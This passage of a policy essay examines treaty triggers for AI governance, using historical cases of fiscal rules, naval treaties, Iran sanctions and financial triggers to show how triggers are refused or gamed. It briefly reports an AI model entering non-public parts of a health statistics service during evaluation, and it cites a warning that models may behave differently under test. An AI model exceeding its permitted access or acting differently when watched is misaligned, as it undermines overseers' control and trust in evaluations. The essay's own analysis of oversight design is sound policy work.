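When two-thirds of the members use an exception, it is close to a new rule. Still, the ceiling and end date limit it, and members must follow the ordinary rules for their other spending. The clause carries no fee, but lenders impose their own price. Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* reported in September 2026 that only Italy and Greece had asked to use the energy part, because other governments feared how bond markets would react. Investors might instead be eager to fund developers in a state that escaped an AI obligation, so a treaty would have to include its own deterrent.

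### America's automatic cuts

The United States tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985. The law set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded a year's target by more than $10 billion, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference, half of them from defense.

The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the official who made the final determination could not do so, because Congress could remove him from office. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

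| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | – | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

By 1990 the law would have required automatic cuts of more than $80 billion. That November, Congress replaced the targets with limits on the spending it approves each year and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits must not add to the deficit. The new rules depended on what Congress did rather than on the size of the deficit, which also grows in a recession. An AI treaty should likewise penalize a state for something it controls, such as authorizing a banned training run, and not for a general rise in AI capabilities.

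Congress tried automatic cuts again in 2011. A committee of its members had to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, cuts of about that size would be split equally between defense, which Republicans tended to protect, and other programs, which Democrats tended to protect. The threat was supposed to force a compromise, but the committee gave up in November 2011.

This time the trigger worked, after a two-month delay. On March 1, 2013, about $85 billion in cuts for that fiscal year began. Both parties disliked the cuts, but they couldn't agree on a replacement, so the default took effect. Congress then weakened it over time. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights, and within a week Congress found money for the controllers. That December it restored $63 billion over two years, and approved larger increases in 2015, 2018 and 2019.

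An automatic measure stays in force only while those who could repeal it disagree about what should replace it. Two AI powers that disagree about many other things might still both want to end a costly halt.

### When others build more

The naval treaties between the world wars handled refusal differently. Unlike an escalation ladder, their "escalator clauses" loosened the rules by releasing the parties from a limit if another country built beyond it.

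The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under Article 21, if shipbuilding by a country outside the limits materially affected a party's security, that party could notify the others and build more. The others could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

Japan left the next round of talks in January 1936. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. Britain had prepared to comply and, in a hurry to rebuild its fleet, had already committed its next battleships to 14-inch guns. The United States could still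 switch to 16-inch guns, so Britain was left with the weaker ships.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused. The governments treated the refusal as sufficient reason to invoke the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to be suspicious but had underestimated the size of the ships. The previous November, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

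The clauses probably made the treaties easier to sign, since no party had to fall behind an outsider. They also kept the response within a new limit, at least on paper. But they did nothing to stop Japan. A similar AI clause could do more harm, because a second uncontrollable AI system would add another source of danger instead of restoring some balance, as a second large battleship did.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

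The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a trigger that no veto could stop. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. If any party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. The notifying state could withdraw its complaint within the 30 days if the parties resolved the issue.

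This trigger had already failed once, in August 2020, when the United States tried to use it after leaving the deal in 2018. Nearly all the other Council members said the United States no longer had the right to use it, and they disregarded the attempt.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on August 28, 2025. Iran had by then exceeded the deal's limits on its nuclear program, and the right to restore sanctions would expire on October 18. The three offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to negotiations. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed by four votes to nine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote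 on September 26. The sanctions returned the next day.

Russia and China did not accept this. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that the Europeans had no standing to act, because they had broken their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, resolution 2231 had simply expired. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, though the resolution's text seems to favor the Europeans. It requires only that a party believe another has failed to perform, and it merely "encourages" use of the dispute procedure.

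The disagreement soon affected enforcement. The restored sanctions included a panel of experts to report violations, but *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the Council has to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did. The trigger had allowed the sanctions to return without facing a veto, but an extension of the panel's mandate could still be vetoed. Russia and China vetoed it on September 17, 2026, although 11 members voted for it.

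The sanctions remain in effect and, among other things, freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Governments that recognize them can apply them without help from Moscow, Beijing or Tehran. But the sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. A year later, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred it to the Security Council (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so the sanctions are not the only reason Iran remains out of compliance. But because the trigger restored all the sanctions at once, the Europeans had little left to threaten under the deal.

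### Firing by vote or by default

The record favors automatic triggers, though not by as much as their supporters might hope.

| Case | What it took to stop the consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 2003 | Just over a third of the weighted votes | No sanctions |
| Spain and Portugal, 2016 | A Commission proposal to cancel the fines | No fines |
| US deficit targets, 1985–1990 | A new law | Small cuts in 1986, then looser targets and a new system |
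| US spending cuts, 2013 | A new law | Cuts took effect, then Congress eased them |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Nine Council votes and no veto | Sanctions returned, but two major powers reject them |

Action usually followed where a vote was needed to stop it, and none followed where a vote was needed to proceed or an official could cancel the penalty. This supports the rule in the illustrative ladder, under which an obligation begins unless a large majority rejects the finding. Everything the obligation needs should start by default too. If inspectors must verify a halt, the parties should appoint and fund them when the treaty begins. A standing panel of judges should be able to rule quickly on whether a notice is valid, and the obligation should apply until it rules. If a right to fire the trigger is due to expire during a dispute, it should continue until the dispute ends.

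Automatic firing makes false alarms more harmful, which is a good reason to pair it with an escape clause. The escape should be temporary, and its price should rise the longer a state uses it. For example, a state might pay $5 billion for the first 30 days, $10 billion for the next 30 and $20 billion for the final 30, after which it must comply or count as having refused. The money could go to the states that kept the rule, since they bear the extra risk.

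A large AI lead could let a state escape later penalties, so states should hand over part of the penalty beforehand. In the worst case in the first table, the state complies only if it would gain less than $33 billion by cheating. A $70 billion deposit with a neutral holder, forfeited if the state refused, would raise that threshold to $103 billion. The EU's rules also provide for deposits that can turn into fines, although no country had lost one by 2016. No deposit would deter a government that expected its lead to make it dominant. The other parties would then need to stop the run, or at least slow it.

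They can do this more easily if the response doesn't require the refusing state's cooperation. Other countries could freeze Iran's assets without its help, for example. The ban on chip sales suggested earlier for countries that reject a stricter rule could also apply to a state that refused a halt, without a further vote. The parties could extend the ban to chipmaking equipment and cloud computing.

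Reciprocity is harder to design. If one state refuses to halt, its rival will not stay halted for long, and a treaty that requires the rival to do so will probably collapse. But if one refusal frees every party from its obligations, they will race when the treaty matters most. The naval treaties' proportional increases suggest a compromise. The other parties could begin with the supply cutoff, and resume training only after a fixed period and only up to the size of the run that broke the limit. Their obligations would return when the refusing state complied. George Downs and David Rocke, whose work Rosendorff and Milner discuss, show that such temporary punishments can also sustain cooperation, although usually in less ambitious agreements.

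The parties should also treat a refusal to admit testers as a positive test, as the three naval powers in effect did with Japan's silence. Otherwise a state could avoid the trigger by blocking the test.

None of these rules would stop the two leading AI powers from refusing together, as France and Germany in effect did in 2003. In the ladder, their governments appoint six of the seven panel members, so together they could reject any finding. Giving other countries enough seats to block a rejection would make joint refusal harder, but the two powers would then have to accept a halt that neither wanted.

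## How are triggers gamed?

A state that openly refuses a triggered obligation faces the penalties. It may be able to avoid them by gaming the trigger, which means controlling whether the trigger fires while leaving the danger unchanged. Each way of doing this exploits a different part of the commitment.

| Part attacked | What the party does | Possible form in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The activity | Keeps it just under the trigger level | Splits a large training run between two companies |
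| The reading | Lowers the reported value | Reports only the lowest of several test scores |
| The monitoring | Doesn't measure | Keeps too few records to notice incidents |
| The determining body | Delays its decision | Disputes the test method while the model stays in use |
| The trigger level | Redefines the threshold | Rewrites the description of a dangerous ability |
| A rival's obligations | Provokes the trigger | Stages an incident with the rival's model |

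The underlying problem is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose negotiators require a license for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer cuts a planned run from 2 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes up the lost capability in other ways. If other developers do the same, regulators can no longer use training compute to identify the most capable models, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

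A trigger can also miss a danger because its designers chose the wrong signpost or level. Better inspection won't fix that, so we can ask whether a failed trigger would have worked if everyone had measured and reported honestly. The answer differs among three well-known financial cases.

### Greece's deficit

The EU's procedure for deficits above 3% of GDP relies on figures that each government supplies. In spring 2009 Greece reported a planned deficit of 3.7% for that year, and in October it raised the figure to 12.5%. By November 2010 the estimate had risen again, from 13.6% to 15.4%, MNI reported.

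Much of that increase was not manipulation. The original 3.7% was a forecast, and the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes the October revision to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions.

The deliberate misreporting the Commission found was in the figures for past years, mainly 2008. The finance ministry's accounting office had calculated that accrued interest should add €495 million to Greece's deficit that year, but it reported only €45 million. It also counted as revenue €300 million that had only moved between government accounts, and left out a €210 million correction for canceled financial contracts. In October 2009 Greece raised its reported 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, an increase of about €6.3 billion. These three items account for €960 million of that, or about 15%. The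 statistics service had also left out about €1 billion of unpaid hospital bills from 2005–2008 that its own survey had found.

Some other errors were probably honest, such as a €650 million overestimate of tax revenue. The largest item in the revision, €2.5 billion of hospital bills, raised the 2008 deficit. The finance ministry told the statistics service to add the bills just after a change of government. It had no evidence that they all belonged to that year, and the statistics service objected. The Commission called this a wrong methodological decision, not deliberate misreporting. But a new government has a reason to assign old debts to its predecessor, so inspectors shouldn't assume that a figure was reported honestly just because it has become worse.

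Greece's false figures for 2008 made its breach look smaller but did not hide it, since the reported deficit of 5.0% was already above the trigger. The 2007 figure mattered more because Greece reported a deficit of 2.8%, just under the trigger. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, got that figure raised to 3.5% after visits in 2008. However, the Commission attributed the corrections from that period mainly to problems with method.

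Eurostat had visited Greece ten times since 2004 and published five formal reservations about Greek data without discovering how much officials were interfering with it. Eurostat could check whether a country had applied the accounting rules, but it had no power to audit the records behind the figures. The rules relied on governments to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for fraud. Greek officials could also delay. In October 2009 they left Eurostat's questions unanswered for nine days, then sent new figures the afternoon before Eurostat was due to publish.

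Greece's misreporting was gaming because the deficit trigger would have worked better with honest reporting. In July 2010 the EU gave Eurostat the power to examine source data, according to the European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011). Eurostat used this power to calculate the 15.4% figure for Greece's deficit and withdrew its reservation about the Greek data, as Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010) reports.

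### The pandemic bonds

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up a fund to help the poorest countries respond to large outbreaks. Part of the money came from bonds that it sold to investors in 2017. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some of their money to the fund. In return, they earned interest of 6.5% or 11.1% above a standard lending rate, depending on the risk, according to Gulf Times.

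For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 250 cases in total, and 250 deaths in the countries that the World Bank's lending arms serve;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases; and
- exponential growth in cases in the countries that the World Bank serves.

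Because the outbreak had to meet every condition, the last one met determined the date. The 12 weeks, counted from December 31, 2019, ended on March 24, 2020. The growth condition was first met on March 31, but the calculation also needed data from the following week, and the independent firm responsible did not report the result until April 17. Ten days later the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. They had received all of the money by September 30.

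Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* describes a four-month wait for the payout. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so a fund meant to help contain one should pay sooner. The growth condition was also hard to interpret. Just before an earlier check, at which the bonds did not pay out, one asset manager calculated that they would, while another thought growth was still too slow.

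There is no sign that anyone manipulated the figures. The World Bank chose the conditions with the World Health Organization, using data on past outbreaks. The problem was the design, since honest reporting would not have shortened the 12 weeks.

The World Bank points out that when the bonds paid out, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. By that count, the payout came early in their epidemics. But countries that can't afford many tests report few cases, so the figure is weak evidence that the money came in time. Poor testing could also have delayed the payout by reducing the number of cases and deaths that counted toward the trigger.

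The fund also had a cash window, through which donors could approve payments case by case. It paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, and the money could arrive within days of approval. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the insurance, which the World Bank did not renew after July 2020.

Negotiators of AI agreements who worry about false alarms may be tempted to add conditions in the same way. A halt that required a certain number of deaths in two countries would almost never start by mistake, but it would come too late to stop a fast-moving danger.

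### Credit Suisse's bonds

Banks sell a kind of bond that absorbs losses in a crisis. Holders of Credit Suisse's version would lose their money if the bank's capital ratio fell below 7%. The ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its assets, weighted by risk. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, it was reporting a ratio of about 14%, twice the trigger level.

A year earlier, the bank had CHF 37.7 billion of this capital and CHF 274 billion of weighted assets. It could have lost more than CHF 18 billion before the ratio fell to 7%. It lost CHF 7.3 billion in 2022 and raised CHF 4 billion in new capital. But clients withdrew a net CHF 111 billion in the last three months of that year, and the ratio doesn't measure withdrawals. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, concluded that clients, investors and the markets had lost confidence in the bank and that withdrawals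 had brought it close to insolvency.

The bonds had another trigger, linked to government support and the bank's survival. On March 19, as part of the bank's rescue by UBS, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all the bonds, worth about CHF 16.5 billion. Canceling the debt increased the bank's capital, which is why its capital ratio was 20.3% at the end of that month.

About 3,000 bondholders challenged the order, and a Swiss court ruled in their favor in October 2025. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the contractual trigger had not been met, because the bank still had enough capital and the government's support had provided only cash. The court also found the emergency rule behind the order unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal. In October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court overturned the lower court's ruling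 in a separate case about canceled staff bonuses, but Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the court had not yet decided the bond case. Whether the trigger had been met was therefore still unsettled more than three years after the write-off.

This failure was also mainly one of design, although the capital figures did make the bank look stronger than it was. In 2017 FINMA had allowed Credit Suisse to phase in a stricter way of valuing its holdings. Switzerland's Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) found that without this concession, the bank would have missed its capital requirements narrowly in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2022. The concession was legal, and missing those requirements would not necessarily have taken the ratio below 7%. But the concession shows how a supervisor can weaken a measure for one institution without changing the official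 threshold.

The committee also criticized the rules for overlooking important market indicators. Credit Suisse's share price would have given a faster warning, since it fell by more than 30% in one day that March. However, a trigger based on the share price would be easier to set off deliberately. Speculators could bet against the bank, spread rumors, and profit when the trigger fired and frightened other investors. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice between slow indicators and faster ones that a rival could more easily set off.

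### How an AI treaty could be gamed

A compute limit would probably be the easiest trigger to game. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to another, which trains it further with the same amount. Neither company has exceeded the limit, but the finished model has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could also move a training run to a country outside the treaty and bring the model back. Or it could train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which would pass on some of the larger model's ability without adding much to the small model's compute count.

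A developer can game a capability test without publishing a false score. Suppose that a trigger fires if a model completes at least 25 of 50 tasks, and that a model has a 55% chance of completing each one. The model has about a 20% chance of falling short in any one round. If the developer runs five rounds and reports only the lowest score, the chance of staying under the trigger rises to about 67%, and with ten rounds it rises to about 89%. A developer could get a similar result by testing an early version of the model or by choosing tests on which it expects a low score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a model may behave differently under test than in real use.

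Incident triggers depend even more on the party that reports the incidents. If a level 3 incident triggers an investigation and a level 2 incident doesn't, a developer has a reason to describe a serious failure as a near miss with no lasting effects. That may be an honest judgment, so gaming would be hard to prove in a single case. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as a developer's incidents all being rated just below the trigger. Inspectors could look for the same pattern in compute reports. Many runs just under the limit and almost none just above it would suggest that developers were planning around the rule.

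### Counter-measures and their costs

| Way of gaming | Counter-measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under the level | An anti-avoidance rule that adds up all the training behind a model | Honest developers can't always tell in advance what will count |
| Lowering the reading | Several independent indicators and unannounced tests | More false alarms and more exposure of secrets |
| Falsifying records | Protected whistleblowers and access to source data | Some accusations will be false, and insiders may reveal secrets |
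| Not measuring | A duty to measure, with missing data counting as a fired trigger | Equipment failures can trigger obligations |
| Delaying the decision | A deadline after which the finding stands | Less time to correct mistakes |
| Redefining the threshold | Testing against both the old and new wording | Twice as much testing |
| Provoking a rival's trigger | An investigation of who caused the event before the heaviest duties begin | A slower response to real emergencies |

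An anti-avoidance rule could treat training by different companies as one run if it contributes to the same model. It could also apply the treaty's duties to any model that developers offer in member countries, wherever they trained it. Tax authorities often have a general power to disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A treaty body could have a similar power, but it would have to judge motives, and rival states might dispute its judgments. It would be simpler to attach lighter duties at lower levels of compute, so developers would gain less by staying just under the limit.

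Using several indicators makes a trigger harder to game only if they come from different sources. More statistics from the Greek finance ministry would not have exposed its own misreporting. Checking a developer's training compute records against power meter readings and chip counts would force a cheater to falsify all three consistently.

Unannounced tests work best against cheating that lasts a long time. If inspectors visit at four random times a year and would recognize a violation on sight, they have about a 68% chance of catching one that lasts 13 weeks, but only about a 15% chance of catching one that lasts two weeks. Eleven visits would raise the chance of catching the 13-week violation to about 96%, but each visit also gives a rival's inspectors another chance to learn secrets. Unannounced tests of the finished model are less intrusive. Developers should also have to register each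 round of tests beforehand and report every result, which would stop them from reporting only the lowest score.

A duty to measure is weak if a party is better off breaking it than reporting an unwelcome result. Treating missing data as a fired trigger removes that advantage, just as the rule suggested earlier does for states that refuse to admit testers. But accidental equipment failures could then trigger obligations. Suppose that 20 instruments each have a 1% chance of missing a monthly reading. At least one reading would be missing in about 18% of months, so a false alarm is likely within a year. If every instrument has an independent backup, that falls to about 0.2% of months. The backups would cost money but would make a strict rule much more acceptable. Allowing a few days for repairs would also help, provided that developers couldn't use the model in the meantime.

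Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments and audits miss. In October 2009 the head of Greece's statistics service repeatedly told Eurostat that politicians were interfering with the deficit figures. A later official's treatment shows why such people need protection. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund, took over the newly independent statistics agency in August 2010 and oversaw the figures that Eurostat finally accepted. Greek courts later gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the 2009 figures without his board's approval. Bruegel's *The European Union must defend Andreas Georgiou* notes that the European statistics code gave him sole responsibility for them.

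The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in March 2023 that Greece had violated Andreas Georgiou's right to a fair trial, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025). Greece's supreme court did not annul his conviction until September 2026, after what Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) calls 15 years of persecution.

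Georgiou had European law and an international court on his side, but he still went through years of trials before he was vindicated. An engineer who reported a secret training run to a rival state's inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage. A treaty that relies on such reports should give the people who make them a confidential channel to the inspectorate, money for lawyers and the right to live in another member country. Governments will hesitate to agree, because someone who reveals a hidden training run may also reveal the model's design.

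## Would rival states agree to triggers in advance?

Penalties for refusal and safeguards against gaming help only if states sign the treaty that contains them. The main reason to seek signatures early is that governments may not yet know which countries a rule will hurt.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), they argued that people choosing a general, long-lasting rule can't easily predict what position they will be in when it applies, so they have a reason to choose one they could accept in any position. Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, extended the idea to treaties in 1989. He argued that negotiators who know what each country stands to gain tend to fight over how the gains are divided, while those who are unsure have more reason to look for a fair arrangement.

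Suppose an AI treaty would be worth $40 billion to each of two states, and whichever state reached the trigger first would then lose $60 billion.

| Chance that A is first | Expected gain for A | Expected gain for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 65% | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| 80% | –$8 billion | $28 billion |
| 95% | –$17 billion | $37 billion |

The treaty is worth $20 billion to the two states together in every row. But if A thinks its chance of being first is above two-thirds, it will refuse to sign unless B pays it. At 80%, any payment between $8 billion and $28 billion would leave both better off.

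The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that the longer a deal will last, the more each side can gain by holding out for better terms. A fixed term with an option to renew would reduce that incentive, but it would also make it easier for negotiators to guess who would lose before the treaty expired.

A treaty with triggers would burden states from the start, because they would have to pay for tests and monitoring equipment and let a rival's inspectors see some of their secrets. Supporters of triggers also argue that a conditional promise imposes no burden until its trigger is met, which is nearly true of a company's promise about its own models. But a promise that imposes little burden at signing is weak evidence of good faith, since a government that intends to refuse later can sign it as readily as one that intends to comply.

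### Can the United States and China see who would lose?

The obvious objection is that states are no longer uncertain about who will reach a trigger first. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips. He also wants American developers to keep their lead, which he calls the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will expect its own developers to reach a capability trigger first, like state A in the bottom row.

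Still, neither government knows which danger will appear first, whose model will cause the next serious incident, or who will lead in five years. It may therefore be harder to predict which country an incident trigger would affect than which a capability trigger would. Even so, the three cases from 2026 discussed earlier all involved American models, although this may be because American developers disclose more.

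An essay in Lawfare argues that a close race strengthens the case for a truce, because the existing balance of power survives if both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time. On this view, the two governments should want an agreement most when neither can tell who is ahead. But in a close race, a little cheating could decide the outcome, so the truce would need better verification than one between a clear leader and a distant follower.

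When the gap is large, a halt freezes the leader's advantage. That may suit the leader, but it gives the other state a reason to delay the halt until it has caught up. The leader could offer some of its technology in return for restraint, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. On November 16, 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers.

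A state close to the trigger might also race to pass it before the treaty applies, hoping that existing models will be exempt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided one version of this problem by recognizing as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could qualify by rushing to test. An AI treaty could likewise cover any model whose training began after a date already past, or cover every model regardless of age. Neither rule would undo research that a model had already done for its successors, so the two states would probably need a temporary standstill while they negotiated.

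### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, though the two look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, but it will race if it expects the other to.

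The chance of disaster can determine which game two states are playing. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 60. A disaster is worth –100 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. For simplicity, the chance of disaster is the same whether one state races or both do.

| This state | Its rival | Average result if the chance of disaster is 10% | Average result if it is 30% |
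|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Restrains | 80 | 40 |
| Races | Races | 35 | 5 |
| Restrains | Races | –10 | –30 |

At 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing alone (80) than under mutual restraint (60). At 30%, it is an assurance game, with outcomes ranked in the same order as in the stag hunt in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. With these numbers, the game changes from one type to the other at 20%.

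Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that a classic nuclear arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma but denies that the AI race is one. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under identifiable conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

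Other analysts start from the opposite assumption. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each state's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. The paper then adds decisive new weapons, repeated dealings and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated dealings differs from that of the simple compliance model discussed earlier, in which repetition helped rivals cooperate, as it often does.

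Most of this disagreement is about the inputs, especially how likely a disaster is and whether it would strike the winner too. A trigger might help because a government that puts the risk at 10% has no reason to restrain its developers today, but could promise to do so if tests raised its estimate above 20%. In the earlier example of two independent tests, two alarms raised the probability of danger from 2% to about 62%, well above the level at which a government would see an assurance game. But for a government that started at 0.2%, the same alarms raised it to only about 14%, so that government would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

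The alarm may also raise the value of winning, since it shows that a model has become more capable. If winning became worth 200 instead of 100, the game would change only when the chance of disaster passed about 47%. A capability trigger therefore works best when states learn much more from the test about the danger than about the value of winning.

Even in an assurance game, restraint depends on confidence that the rival will also hold back. In the 30% column, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance of that is at least 64%. If the chance of disaster were 50%, the threshold would be only about 29%. Wagman also argues that restraint is rational only when each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained. A state that lacks this confidence and believes its rival is close to superintelligence may consider attacking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the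 Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations for the summit that followed were low. On September 24, as Xi visited Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Yet Xi urged AI safeguards at the summit (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

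The US and China nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The article reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

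The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to a shared AI trigger. Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing public about what counts as a serious incident, who will staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert. The governments have therefore announced the first step of an escalation ladder without publishing what triggers it or any obligation beyond notification.

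Those gaps could be dangerous in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. The severity scale suggested earlier would help, because the governments might agree, for example, to report every incident at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

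Rival states would also have to decide whose incidents count. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individuals. The incident did not directly affect the United States or China, but China might still want to know that an American model could do this, and Australia would presumably want a warning too.

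On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next stage to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the November round.

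The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the value of some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement in major military decisions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

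This is progress, since both governments have now publicly accepted that they need to talk to each other about AI risks. It is still far from an obligation to test or halt models when a trigger is met. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

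### Agreements without the two leading powers

Other governments are trying to move sooner. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

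The Paris signatories could still do useful groundwork by defining a serious incident and sharing alerts for a year. Washington and Beijing would then have a tested definition to copy. However, the companies that signed the Call accepted no limit that would put them at a disadvantage to non-signatories, so we can infer little from it about whether they would accept a trigger that did.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty with calibrated instruments and detailed triggers, but it might be enough for governments to agree on general duties and a procedure for adding triggers later.

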